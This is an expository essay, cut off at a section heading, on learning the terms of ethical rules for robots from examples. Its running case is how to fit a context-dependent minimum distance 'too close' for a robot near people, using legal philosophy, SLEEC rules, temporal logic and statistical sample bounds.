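# Learning the terms of ethical rules from examples: what "too close" means for a robot near a person

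## Rules whose terms are learned from examples

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how to keep machines within moral and legal limits. One of its methods is to learn the terms of a rule from examples. People write the rule and keep it in a form they can read and argue about. A learning program then uses recorded behaviour, people's judgements or earlier decisions to estimate the quantities that the wording leaves open. The method suits rules that are easy to state but hard to make exact, such as many rules about how to behave around other people.

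Take a robot that works among people, in a hospital corridor or a kitchen, under this rule: the robot must not come too close to a person, unless it is handing something over. The rule has a prohibition (do not come too close), an exception (handing something over) and a term, "too close", on which the prohibition hangs. A robot cannot apply the term as it stands. It can measure distance, though, so a natural translation of "too close" is "distance below a threshold that depends on context". The robot then breaks the rule when

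*distance to the person < d(c)*, and it is not handing anything over.

The context *c* consists of the features of the situation that the right distance depends on, such as the robot's speed, its task, the place and the person. The distance *d(c)* is a parameter that the rule leaves open, and it needs a value before a machine can apply the rule. It is also a threshold, because it marks the point where the prohibition begins to apply.

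People write the prohibition and its exception for handovers, decide to measure distance, and usually choose which features of the context may count. Only the values of *d(c)*, the minimum distance in context *c*, come from examples. Fitting might give half a metre for a slow robot in a narrow corridor and two metres for a fast one in a hall (the numbers are invented). The exception also has an open term, because someone has to decide when a handover begins. For example, it is unclear whether one has begun when a robot drives up to a patient with a cup nobody asked for.

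### Why "too close" resists definition in advance

The best-known account of the difficulty comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), who imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into the public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly forbids an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it, and that around this core lies a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logic cannot settle these cases because the facts do not come already classified, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

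Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less secure than this. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded, Schauer writes, that the wording of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. A similar problem arises for the robot if a person collapses and it is carrying a defibrillator. It has to come well inside any sensible threshold, and the written exception for handovers does not clearly apply.

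Friedrich Waismann named this property of words "open texture" in a 1945 paper. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a predicate as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, which he found in words like "heap" and "pink" that people use in a fluctuating way: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the remedy with "tall", since people could agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They illustrate open texture with a borrowed example, "mother". The word caused no trouble while the woman who produced the ovum, the woman who carried the child and the woman who raised it were normally the same person. Once technology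 separated these roles, there was no right answer as to which woman was the real mother.

"Too close" is both vague and open-textured. It is vague because three centimetres is too close and ten metres is not, but people waver and disagree about the distances in between. Setting a minimum distance *d* settles those cases, even if people dispute the number. It is open-textured because in some situations it is unclear what to measure, or whether distance is still what matters. The robot's base might stay two metres away while its arm reaches over someone's shoulder, the person might be standing behind a glass wall, or the robot might be a drone hovering overhead. No value of *d* resolves these cases. Cases of open texture typically "come out of the blue", as Shapiro puts it elsewhere, whereas the borderline cases of a vague word fall on a scale known beforehand.

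Shapiro and Roberts also observe that open texture often becomes apparent when something everybody took for granted stops being true. For example, Rule 161 of the British Highway Code asks drivers to use all mirrors effectively throughout a journey. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) asks what this means for an autonomous car whose sensors look directly into the blind spots, and whether such a car still needs mirrors. The question arises because the drafters assumed a driver with eyes at the front of the head, not because they were vague about mirrors. Shapiro and Roberts write that when a case like this turns up, the community can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new words. Some open texture may remain afterwards.

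Philosophers dispute how clean the distinction between open texture and vagueness is. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann was wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and that fluctuating use is a poor account of vagueness. Recent writing on AI often conflates the two. *Metis AI* (2026), for instance, lists "normative open texture" among the features that make a task hard for AI, and defines it to include norms that are vague, evolving or permanently contested. The distinction is useful for learning a threshold because examples can supply a number on a scale that someone has already chosen, but they help much less when the scale itself is wrong.

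### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the engineering question of machine ethics as how a society, once it has worked out the right thing for a machine to do, can make sure the machine does it. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) defines the two traditional approaches. In a top-down approach, people write explicit rules or constraints into the system, for example that a self-driving car must never strike a human. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns right and wrong from examples of correct decisions, such as recordings of people driving. According to the same paper, written rules fail when they are too general for an unusual case, and learned behaviour fails when a case that ought to be an exception looks very different from anything in the training data.

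The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) notes that a driverless car following this law might refuse to shift into gear, because leaving the driveway carries some risk of hurting someone. Engineers could keep adding rules for such cases, but the paper calls this "a somewhat futile task" because vehicles will keep meeting new situations.

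In a hybrid approach, as the word is used here, people write the rule and data determine some of its terms. The hope is that people can still inspect the rule but need not foresee every number in it. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, also call their position hybrid, but they mean that they start from general principles at the top and constrain the robot's particular tasks at the bottom. Humans write everything in their process, partly because the team thought robots could make only limited use of machine learning at the time.

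Their work belongs to ethics by design, the practice of building ethical requirements into a system during development instead of checking or correcting it afterwards. Townsend and colleagues use the near-synonym "ethical design" for a process that considers or embeds values or principles when designing a product or technology. Taking this approach seriously can mean cancelling a project. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which failure at any stage rules out deployment, and describes a cancelled project as a good outcome if the alternative was a robot that violates norms.

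### SLEEC rules and the curtain example

Townsend and colleagues introduced a format that a number of research groups now use. They call its products SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms from which people derive them. Their example is a robot that helps a person to dress at home and can also work the curtains. Slightly reworded, the finished rule runs:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them,
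- unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves them closed and explains why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens them after all.

The opening line is the default. Each "unless" is a defeater, also called a hedge clause, which sets aside what came before it. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, spell out the order of evaluation: the robot works through the clauses from top to bottom, and a later clause takes priority over an earlier one. With this convention the rule turns into ordinary logic. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, write it as

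*(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)*.

The robot senses whether the user asks for open curtains (*a*), is dressed (*d*) and is highly distressed (*h*). The remaining letters stand for what the robot must do: open the curtains (*o*), not open them (*n*), or tell the user why they stay shut (*s*). Under the default, the robot opens the curtains for a user who is dressed and highly distressed, because the distress clause applies only to someone who is undressed.

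Townsend and colleagues develop such a rule in five stages. They want users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, developers and members of the public to take part.

1. The participants identify the principles that bear on the robot and its setting. The starting list is W. D. Ross's seven duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice), and law, professional codes and cultural sources extend it.
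2. They find a practical stand-in, or proxy, for each principle and connect it to something the robot can do. Obeying instructions is a proxy for respecting autonomy, and voice recognition makes it possible. This yields a preliminary rule: open the curtains when told to.
3. They look for ways in which the preliminary rule could damage some other norm. Open curtains may expose a person who is half dressed, so privacy is a concern.
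4. They identify the conflict, here between autonomy and privacy, decide which principle weighs more in this setting, and write a defeater. This is where the clause about the undressed user comes from.
5. They label the rule, assess its effect on each principle and examine it again. A refusal might badly upset the user, which is a harm in itself, and so they add the clause about high distress. Any new concern sends the rule back to stage three.

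The loop has no natural end. Townsend and colleagues mention another defeater they could have written, for a user who wants the curtains open at night with the lights off. They quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They advise stopping when another round would add no confidence.

Once the rules exist, software can check them against each other. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, a care robot had to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule would have prevented the robot from calling for the people who needed help most. Logical analysis exposed the fault, and the repair was to count a refusal only if the person is responsive.

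### The terms that the format leaves open

Checks like that one examine the structure of the rules and assume that the robot knows whether the user is undressed or highly distressed. A condition in this format may compare a measured value with a limit. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, show a rule with the condition that an emergency level exceeds L4. The format does not supply the limit, but sometimes people can just write it down. One of the nine rules that De Sanctis and colleagues drew up for a robot in a rehabilitation centre requires a one-minute rest between exercises, which needs no learning. But the same rule also requires the robot to suspend the session if the user has "physical issues" from the exercises, a term as open to interpretation as "distressed".

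Small differences in such terms are easy to miss. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) calls the last condition in its compact version of the curtain rule UserDistressed, although the explanation still uses "highly distressed". The logic is the same either way, but the user has less privacy if the robot reacts to mild distress, because it will open the curtains far more often while the person is undressed.

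When people define a rule's terms by hand, the numbers they choose can change the outcome. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. To define "dressed", the user gives each garment a score and sets a threshold of 0.8. A T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) together pass, while a sock and a hat (0.23 together) fail. A nightgown scores exactly 0.8, so it counts as dressed, but it would not if the user had set the threshold at 0.81.

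To judge whether a person is "highly distressed", the program uses their age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It works out how well the readings match each combination of labels, such as "old, high, high, high", and gives each combination a distress level *D* of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The overall score is a weighted average, *Σ wD / Σ w*, where a combination's weight *w* is how well its worst-matching reading fits its label. In the worked example the score is 0.635, which is above the cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

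That 0.6 comes from the curves that Assadi and Inverardi drew, in which the "high" region dominates above that value, and not from observing distressed people. The heart-rate bands are also odd. For a 40-year-old, "medium" runs from 90 to 153 beats a minute, which is 50 to 85 per cent of 180, the common estimate of maximum heart rate at that age. This range looks like a guide to exercise, and a frightened person in bed may never leave it. The paper achieves its aim of showing how a vague word can become a computation, but the case study does not test whether the computation agrees with anyone's idea of high distress.

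A rule's terms may be learned from examples without anybody deciding that they should be. The dressing robot described by Townsend and colleagues was to use machine learning to detect distress in speech and facial expressions. The people who labelled the training data would then have decided what "distressed" means for the robot, perhaps without ever seeing the rule. Calinescu and colleagues' process makes this step explicit by structuring the training data to mark which situations comply with a rule and which violate it.

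### Kinds of example

Researchers have several sorts of material from which to fit a term like "too close".

- A demonstration is a recorded piece of behaviour that people take to respect the rule, such as the path a hospital porter steers around patients.
- A factual label is an annotator's answer to whether a feature is present: "the robot is near the person".
- A normative label is an annotator's answer to whether the behaviour breaks the rule: "the robot is too close". Awad and colleagues collected judgements of this type when they asked whether a customer who has dropped a spoon may skip the queue at a deli to get another.
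- A comparison ranks two options without judging either on its own, and it may hold only in some contexts. The example in Awad and colleagues is a diner who prefers red wine to white if the meal includes meat.
- A measured reaction is something a person does or undergoes when the robot approaches, for instance stepping back or showing a jump in heart rate.
- A court decision applies a legal term to the facts of one dispute. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, describes how such decisions accumulate until they give a general rule much of its content.

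## How a threshold is fitted, and what examples cannot settle

The easiest examples to work with are measured reactions that already come in metres. Suppose a robot drives slowly towards ten people, one at a time, and each of them says "stop" when it has come near enough. Laboratories run experiments of this kind, but the numbers here are fictional. In order of size, the robot stops at

0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.95, 1.10 and 1.40 m.

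Each number is the closest distance that one person accepts. The rule needs a single minimum distance *d* for all ten people, at least until the robot can tell them apart.

### Coverage levels and the cost of each error

A threshold covers a person if it is at least as large as that person's limit, and its coverage level is the share of people it covers. The median of the list is 0.75 m, halfway between the fifth and sixth numbers, so a threshold set there covers five of the ten people. The other five would find the robot too close at some distances that the rule allows.

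A higher coverage level puts the threshold further along the list. A common convention is to use the value at position *1 + (n − 1)q*, where *n* is the number of people and *q* is the coverage level. For 80% coverage, that is position 8.2, a fifth of the way from the eighth number (0.95) to the ninth (1.10), which gives 0.98 m. For 90%, it is position 9.1, a tenth of the way from 1.10 to 1.40, which gives 1.13 m.

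The examples determine a threshold only after someone chooses a coverage level, which means deciding how many people the robot may disturb. An engineer can easily make this decision without noticing. Programming the average of the ten numbers, 0.805 m, amounts to choosing to cover six people out of ten.

One way to choose a threshold deliberately is to compare the harm of the two possible errors. A wrong permission lets the robot crowd someone, while a wrong prohibition makes it wait or take a detour when nobody would have minded. Suppose a wrong permission does 9 units of harm and a wrong prohibition does 1, and let *p* be the chance that a robot at a given distance is intruding. The expected harm is *9p* if the rule allows that distance and *1 − p* if it forbids it. These are equal when *p* = 0.1, so the robot should treat a distance as forbidden whenever the chance of intrusion is at least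 10%. If a wrong permission is *k* times as bad as a wrong prohibition, the cut-off is *1/(k + 1)*.

The chance of intrusion at a given distance is the share of people whose limit is larger than that distance. A 10% cut-off is therefore the same as 90% coverage, and each coverage level corresponds to a cost ratio.

| Coverage level | Threshold | How bad a wrong permission is, compared with a wrong prohibition |
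|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 m | equally bad |
| 80% | 0.98 m | four times as bad |
| 90% | 1.13 m | nine times as bad |

A team that sets the threshold at the median is treating frightening a patient as no worse than a needless detour, even if it doesn't intend to.

Covering 90% of ten volunteers is also different from covering 90% of the people the robot will meet later. Suppose an eleventh person comes from the same population as the first ten. This person's limit is equally likely to fall into any of the eleven gaps around the ten volunteers' limits: below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest. A threshold of 1.13 m lies above nine of the limits, so it is certain to cover only nine of the eleven gaps, or 82%. To guarantee 90%, the threshold has to rise to the largest limit, 1.40 m, which covers ten of the eleven gaps, or 91%.

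Conformal prediction, a statistical method, extends this counting argument to the errors of any fixed model. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) applies it to learned limits. The паper uses the *(1 − α)(1 + 1/N)* point of the list instead of the plain 90% point, where *α* is the permitted error rate and *N* is the number of examples. With ten people and *α* = 0.1, this comes to 0.99, which again means the tenth number. With *α* = 0.05, it comes to 1.045, which is past the end of the list, so ten people are too few to guarantee 95% at any distance.

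### Rules with blanks in them

A stopping distance belongs to a single moment, but a robot has to keep the rule for as long as it moves. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number, and operators such as "always" (*G*) and "eventually" (*F*) apply them to an interval. The robot's rule becomes

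*G[0,T] (distance ≥ d ∨ handover)*,

which reads: at every moment from 0 to *T*, the distance is at least *d* or the robot is handing something over.

STL also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a piece of behaviour keeps or breaks a rule. For *distance ≥ d* at one moment, the score is the distance minus *d*. "Always" takes the lowest score in the interval and "eventually" the highest. "Or" takes the higher of two scores and "and" the lower. Say the robot passes someone at distances of 2.0, 1.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.8 m, with no handover. If *d* is 0.75 m, the lowest score is 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, so the robot kept the rule with 15 cm to spare. If *d* is 1.13 m, the score is −0.23 and the robot broke it. As Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*, any behaviour that differs from this one by less than the size of the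 score at every moment gets the same verdict. With *d* at 0.75 m, a sensor whose error is always under 15 cm could not have turned this pass into a violation.

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, wrote complete rules and used the robustness score to rank demonstrations from good to bad. Learning a threshold starts instead from a template, a rule with a blank where the number should be. In their survey, Bartocci and colleagues use the term "validity domain" for the set of all values that make an example satisfy the template.

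Three hospital porters each demonstrate how to walk past patients, and their closest distances are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 m. Each demonstration satisfies *G(distance ≥ d)* for every *d* up to its own closest distance, so all three satisfy it for every *d* up to 0.9 m, including half a metre and zero. Examples of good behaviour alone never rule out a lax threshold, because a porter who stays at least 0.9 m from patients also meets every smaller minimum distance.

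### The tightest fit

*TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem for systems such as cars in traffic, where no recordings of bad behaviour exist and nobody can safely make any. Choosing the value with the highest robustness makes this problem worse. In the porters' case, *d* = 0 scores 0.9 and *d* = 0.9 scores 0, so the program would pick *d* = 0, the rule that forbids least. *TeLEx* gives the example of a quantity *x* that always stays above 0, for which the much weaker statement that *x* stays above −100 scores higher.

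TeLEx looks for a tight value instead, meaning one that all the examples satisfy but that at least one of them would break after a very small change. For the porters this is 0.9 m. To find such values quickly, the program replaces the robustness *r* of each basic comparison by

*1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)*.

This value is negative when the example breaks the rule, zero at the boundary, highest just inside it, and close to zero again when the example satisfies the rule by a wide margin. The curve is smooth, so the program can follow its slope to the peak, and Jha and colleagues measured a speed-up of 30 to 100 times over a search that did not use the slope. The number *β* sets how sharp the peak is. For a single demonstration measured in metres, *β* = 20 puts the peak about 15 cm inside the boundary. A larger *β* moves the peak closer to the boundary but makes the calculation somewhat less numerically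 stable.

One test of TeLEx used 221 seconds of data from a car on a main road south of San Francisco. A template said that the speed stays below some value between 15 and 25 whenever the steering angle is beyond 0.2 in either direction. TeLEx set that value at 22.01, slightly above the fastest speed the car reached in a turn. This threshold describes the drive but doesn't show whether 22.01 is a safe speed. In another test, two simulated agents guarded a ten-by-ten grid, each walking to whichever intruder was nearest. TeLEx found that they always stayed at least 4.998 apart. The gap was a side effect of how the agents chose their targets. They had no rule about keeping a distance, though the result looks just like one.

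When a template has two blanks, several pairs of values can fit the examples tightly. Suppose the robot may come nearer than *d* as long as it backs off within *τ* seconds. If a porter never came within 0.9 m of a patient and never spent more than three seconds at a stretch within 1.2 m, then 0.9 m with no grace period is a tight fit, and so is 1.2 m with three seconds' grace. TeLEx has settings that favour tighter numbers or tighter time intervals, which somebody has to choose. A paper in the proceedings *Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design 2020* makes the same point about learning whole rules from good examples. The possible rules range from one that allows everything to one that allows only the recorded examples, and the user has to state how tight the result should be.

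The template limits what the examples can teach. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) reports a run of TeLEx on 20 paths around an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side. The templates described boxes, first with bounds on one coordinate, then with bounds on both, and then with two boxes and a learned time for switching between them. A single box that contains paths on both sides of an obstacle also contains the obstacle, so no choice of bounds lets a single-box template express the rule that the robot should keep out of the middle.

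### Careless demonstrators and faulty recordings

Suppose a fourth porter was in a hurry and passed a patient at 0.4 m. Every example has to satisfy the rule, so the tightest fit falls from 0.9 m to 0.4 m. Adding three hundred careful demonstrations would not raise it again, because the result depends only on the closest pass in the data.

The usual remedy is to let the rule disagree with some of the examples. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that looks for a formula consistent with most of the examples but not all. If one porter in four may break the rule, the tightest fit is 0.9 m again, and if two may, it is 1.1 m. The permitted share works like a coverage level, and the data do not supply it either. The distances also do not show whether the fourth porter was careless or was passing through a doorway where 0.4 m was the most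 room anyone could leave.

A recording can also contain errors. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider logs that list which facts hold at each step, such as "near" or "moving". One faulty "near" reading in an otherwise perfect demonstration would count as evidence against the rule "never near". Their method groups each log with all the logs that differ from it in at most *k* entries, and requires only that at least one log in each group fits the rule. In their tests, this recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. However, someone has to choose *k* in advance, and if it is too high, the program can treat real intrusions as sensor faults.

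Examples of bad behaviour make the problem much easier. If an annotator labels a pass at 0.9 m acceptable, the threshold can be at most 0.9 m. If the annotator also labels a pass at 0.7 m "too close", the threshold must be above 0.7 m. Mell, Bastani and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples*, used this principle to build Quivr, a program that writes queries to pick out patterns in video, such as one car turning in front of another. The queries contain numbers that can take an expert up to an hour to tune by hand. For each labelled example, Quivr computes the value at which the label would change and discards all values on the wrong side of it. When a query has several unknown numbers, each example rules out a whole box of combinations. This method was five times faster than the best earlier pruning method, and Quivr found accurate queries for all 17 test tasks.

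Quivr looks for queries that agree with every label. If one annotator accepts 0.8 m and another calls 1.0 m too close, no threshold agrees with both, so someone still has to choose a coverage level.

Where nobody can supply bad examples, a program may be able to construct them. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, 2026) describes a method that generates behaviour close to each demonstration that would have achieved the demonstrator's goal better, and treats it as probably forbidden. If a porter walks around a patient when a straight path would have been shorter, the straight path presumably came too close to the patient. This inference depends on knowing the porter's goal. If the porter took the longer route to greet a colleague, the robot would infer a limit that does not exist.

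### How many examples it takes

The number of examples needed depends on *ε*, the share of future encounters that the threshold may get wrong, and *δ*, the acceptable chance that an unlucky draw of examples produces a threshold that gets more than that share wrong.

Assume there is a true limit and that every demonstration respects it. The tightest fit is the closest pass so far, which cannot be nearer than the true limit, so the only possible errors are wrong prohibitions. Now take the band of distances just beyond the true limit that contains a share *ε* of all encounters. If even one demonstration falls in the band, the fitted threshold lies in the band too, and it gets at most a share *ε* of encounters wrong. One demonstration misses the band with probability *1 − ε*. All *m* of them miss it with probability *(1 − ε)^m*, which is never more than *e^(−εm)*. Setting this equal to *δ* and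 solving for *m* gives

*m = ln(1/δ)/ε*.

For 1% error with 95% confidence, *ε* is 0.01 and *δ* is 0.05. Since ln 20 is about 3, the formula gives 300 examples. Vaughan (2011), in *Introduction to the PAC Model*, proves the corresponding result for a learner that has labels of both kinds and sets the threshold halfway between the two closest examples with opposite labels. That threshold can be too high or too low, so the formula becomes *ln(2/δ)/ε* and the number rises to 369.

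The same reasoning gives only a weak guarantee from ten people. If the threshold is the largest of their ten limits, 1.40 m, then *(1 − ε)^10* = 0.05 gives an *ε* of 26%, so we can be 95% confident that 1.40 m covers at least 74% of people. The 91% given earlier was an average over all the groups of ten that the laboratory might have recruited. The 74% is lower because it allows for the possibility that this group was unusually tolerant.

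Error here means the share of encounters that the threshold misclassifies, so a threshold with 1% error can still be many centimetres from the true limit. If the true limit is 0.9 m and porters nearly always pass patients at two metres or more, passes between 0.9 m and 1.6 m might make up only 1% of the total. A fitted threshold of 1.5 m would then meet the 1% target, but it would also stop the robot from using most corridors.

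The number of examples needed grows quickly when the threshold depends on context. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the robot is moving fast, whether the person is seated, and whether the corridor is narrow, make 2^10 = 1,024 different contexts. If each context has its own threshold, each needs its own 300 examples, or 307,200 in all. The 95% confidence then applies to each context separately, so around 50 of them could miss the target by chance. For 95% confidence in all of them at once, *δ* has to be 1,024 times smaller, which takes 993 examples per context, or about a million in all.

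An assumption about how the features combine can bring this down. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed distance, only eleven numbers are unknown: a basic distance and ten adjustments. The scenario approach, a method for choosing values that satisfy every sampled requirement, covers problems like this one. In the form given in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), *n* parameters need

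*(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n)*

examples, or about 2,800 for eleven parameters. (For a single parameter the formula gives 800, because it is a convenient upper bound. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) states a sharper condition, which for one parameter reduces to the inequality behind the figure of 300.) The saving depends on the assumption. If a fast robot bothers seated people far more than the two adjustments together suggest, no choice of the eleven numbers will be right for all four combinations of speed and posture.

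These formulas work for any distribution of distances, but the examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the robot will meet. *Performative Scenario Optimization* deals with decisions that change that distribution. Setting a robot's threshold could easily be such a decision, since people may let a familiar robot come closer, or start to avoid one that has crowded them before.

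### Choosing the questions

All these counts are for examples that arrive at random, and most of those are nearly useless. Once someone has labelled 0.9 m acceptable, another pass at 3 m adds nothing. In active learning, the program chooses which examples people label. For one threshold and one person who answers consistently, the best-known strategy is to halve the range of possible thresholds with each question.

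Suppose the limit lies between 0 and 2 m, and the person's actual limit is 0.83 m. The robot tries the midpoint of the remaining range each time: 1.00 m (fine), 0.50 m (too close), 0.75 m (too close), 0.875 m (fine), and so on. After eight questions, the range has shrunk from 200 cm to 200/256 cm, which is less than 1 cm. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of random examples needed to fit a threshold grows in proportion to *1/ε*, where *ε* is the allowed error, while the number of chosen questions grows only with the logarithm of *1/ε*. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that *log₂(m) + 1* chosen questions can replace *m* random labels, so ten questions replace 512 labels.

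Halving has a drawback when the questions are physical trials. For the person with a limit of 0.83 m, four of the eight trials are intrusions, and the first of them brings the robot 33 cm too close. *Auditing* (2013) studies learning when some answers to a question do more harm than others, and shows that a learner can then do better than halving for thresholds on a line. If the only aim is to limit intrusions, the robot can start at 2 m and move forward a centimetre at a time until the person objects. That takes about 120 steps but only one intrusion, of a centimetre or less. Stopping-distance experiments with a slowly approaching robot work in much the same way.

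A program can also choose which demonstrations to ask for. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) observe that a demonstration is informative only where the hidden limit forced a detour. Their program keeps a statistical map of where the limit might be and how uncertain each part is. It finds the most uncertain stretch of the boundary, then picks a start and a goal so that the best route between them should press against the limit there. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a quadcopter, and on a real robot arm, this located the limits more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random. The method assumes that each demonstration is about as smooth and short as the limits permit, which is more plausible for a computed path than for a person's.

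Asking users questions can help find the form of a rule as well as its numbers. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, assume that users can recognise acceptable behaviour but cannot write temporal logic. Their program keeps a list of every candidate rule that fits the user's answers so far. It picks its current best candidate and one other, constructs a sequence of events that one rule allows and the other forbids, and has the user label the sequence as acceptable or not. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two rules. In their example, a service robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. The program found this rule after 20 labelled sequences, or 16 when the user also gave a plain-language hint that a delivery should follow each pickup.

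When it compared all the rival candidates, the program found all 36 target rules, each from up to 5.1 million candidates. It needed fewer than seven questions on average beyond ten initial examples. But the teacher was a simulation that always answered correctly. The program deletes every candidate that contradicts an answer, so one mistake by a real user could permanently remove the right rule. The rules also concern events that either happen or do not, and involve no distances. For the robot near a person, a method like this might establish that handovers are an exception, but the threshold would still need fitting.

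### Missing features and contexts nobody sampled

More examples of the same kind do not help if the data leave out something that matters. In the example of ten stopping distances, the five shortest could have come from trials with a slow robot and the five longest from trials with a fast one, without anyone recording the speed. The threshold for 80% coverage would still be 0.98 m, but it would cover all five people who met the slow robot and only three of the five (60%) who met the fast one, when people want the most room. Collecting ten thousand distances without the speed would make the threshold more precise but would not reveal this difference in coverage.

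A related problem arises when the data record the right features but only some of their values. Puranic and colleagues point out that a demonstration specifies behaviour for only one starting configuration, and that a robot that learns from it may act unsafely in another. Incomplete data can also make a robot too cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden disk. A small neural network that had learned the limits from the whole workspace guided it there safely. When the same network had seen only the half to the left of the disk, the robot stopped short of the goal because the network predicted danger where there was none.

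One response is to make the robot cautious where it has few examples. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents a method that lowers the estimated value of actions in situations unlike the demonstrations. On four simulated tasks, it violated the safety limits less than methods that infer the limits explicitly, but it lost some task performance on the harder ones. According to the paper, the robot can still be too cautious or not cautious enough in poorly covered situations, because the program has to estimate what counts as unfamiliar from the same limited data.

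### Planning up to the limit

The share of encounters for which a threshold is wrong depends on whether a porter or a robot is passing the patient. Porters rarely walk exactly as close to patients as they are allowed to. A robot's planner, the software that picks its route, usually searches for the shortest or fastest path that satisfies the rule. When a person stands near the direct route, that path passes them at exactly the learned distance.

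Suppose the true limit is 0.90 m and the learned one is an unbiased estimate, equally likely to be too low or too high. If the estimate is 0.87 m, the robot passes at 0.87 m and intrudes. If it is 0.93 m, the robot keeps clear. So the robot passes too close about half the time, whether the typical error is 3 cm or 30 cm, though a larger error makes the intrusion worse. This is how a threshold that misjudges 1% of porters' passes can misjudge half of the robot's.

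Choosing among routes makes the problem worse. Suppose three corridors have the same true limit, but the robot estimates each limit independently, with an even chance that each estimate is too low. The planner prefers the corridor with the lowest learned limit because it allows the straightest path. The robot then stays clear only if all three estimates are high enough, so it intrudes seven times out of eight. Ovalle and colleagues describe the general effect. Optimisation selects extreme points, so it systematically exploits small errors in a learned limit, and the resulting plan often breaks the real one.

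The obvious correction is to add a safety margin. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, adding 16 cm to the estimated limit cuts the chance that it is too close to the person from 50% to 5%, but it also forbids more approaches that are acceptable. When there is a single limit and no demonstrator is careless, the tightest fit already includes such a margin, since it can only err by setting the limit too far from the person.

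Ovalle and colleagues calculate the margin from data. They set some examples aside, measure the learned model's error on each, and take a high quantile of those errors using the conformal formula given earlier. The margin grows where a second model predicts larger errors. A plan counts as acceptable only if every plausible value is acceptable. In their experiments, the plans reached the target rate of success. But the guarantee assumes that passing this test does not make a plan more likely to be one the model is wrong about. That is hard to be sure of when the planner searches for the most favourable case it can find.

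An exact threshold does not help either if the robot strays from its planned path. In one version of the simulation in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, the planner used the true limits but a value for the robot's speed that was wrong by 80%. It planned a safe arc around the forbidden disk, but the robot broke the limits in three runs out of five.

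## Arguments for and against writing the rule and learning its terms

The methods for fitting a threshold work equally well for a robot's minimum distance from patients and for the temperature at which a kettle switches off. Whether a moral rule should get its numbers this way is a philosophical question that data on stopping distances can't answer. We can still assess the arguments on both sides by checking whether their premises are true, whether their conclusions follow, and whether those conclusions hold for the robot in the corridor.

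### The case for a written rule

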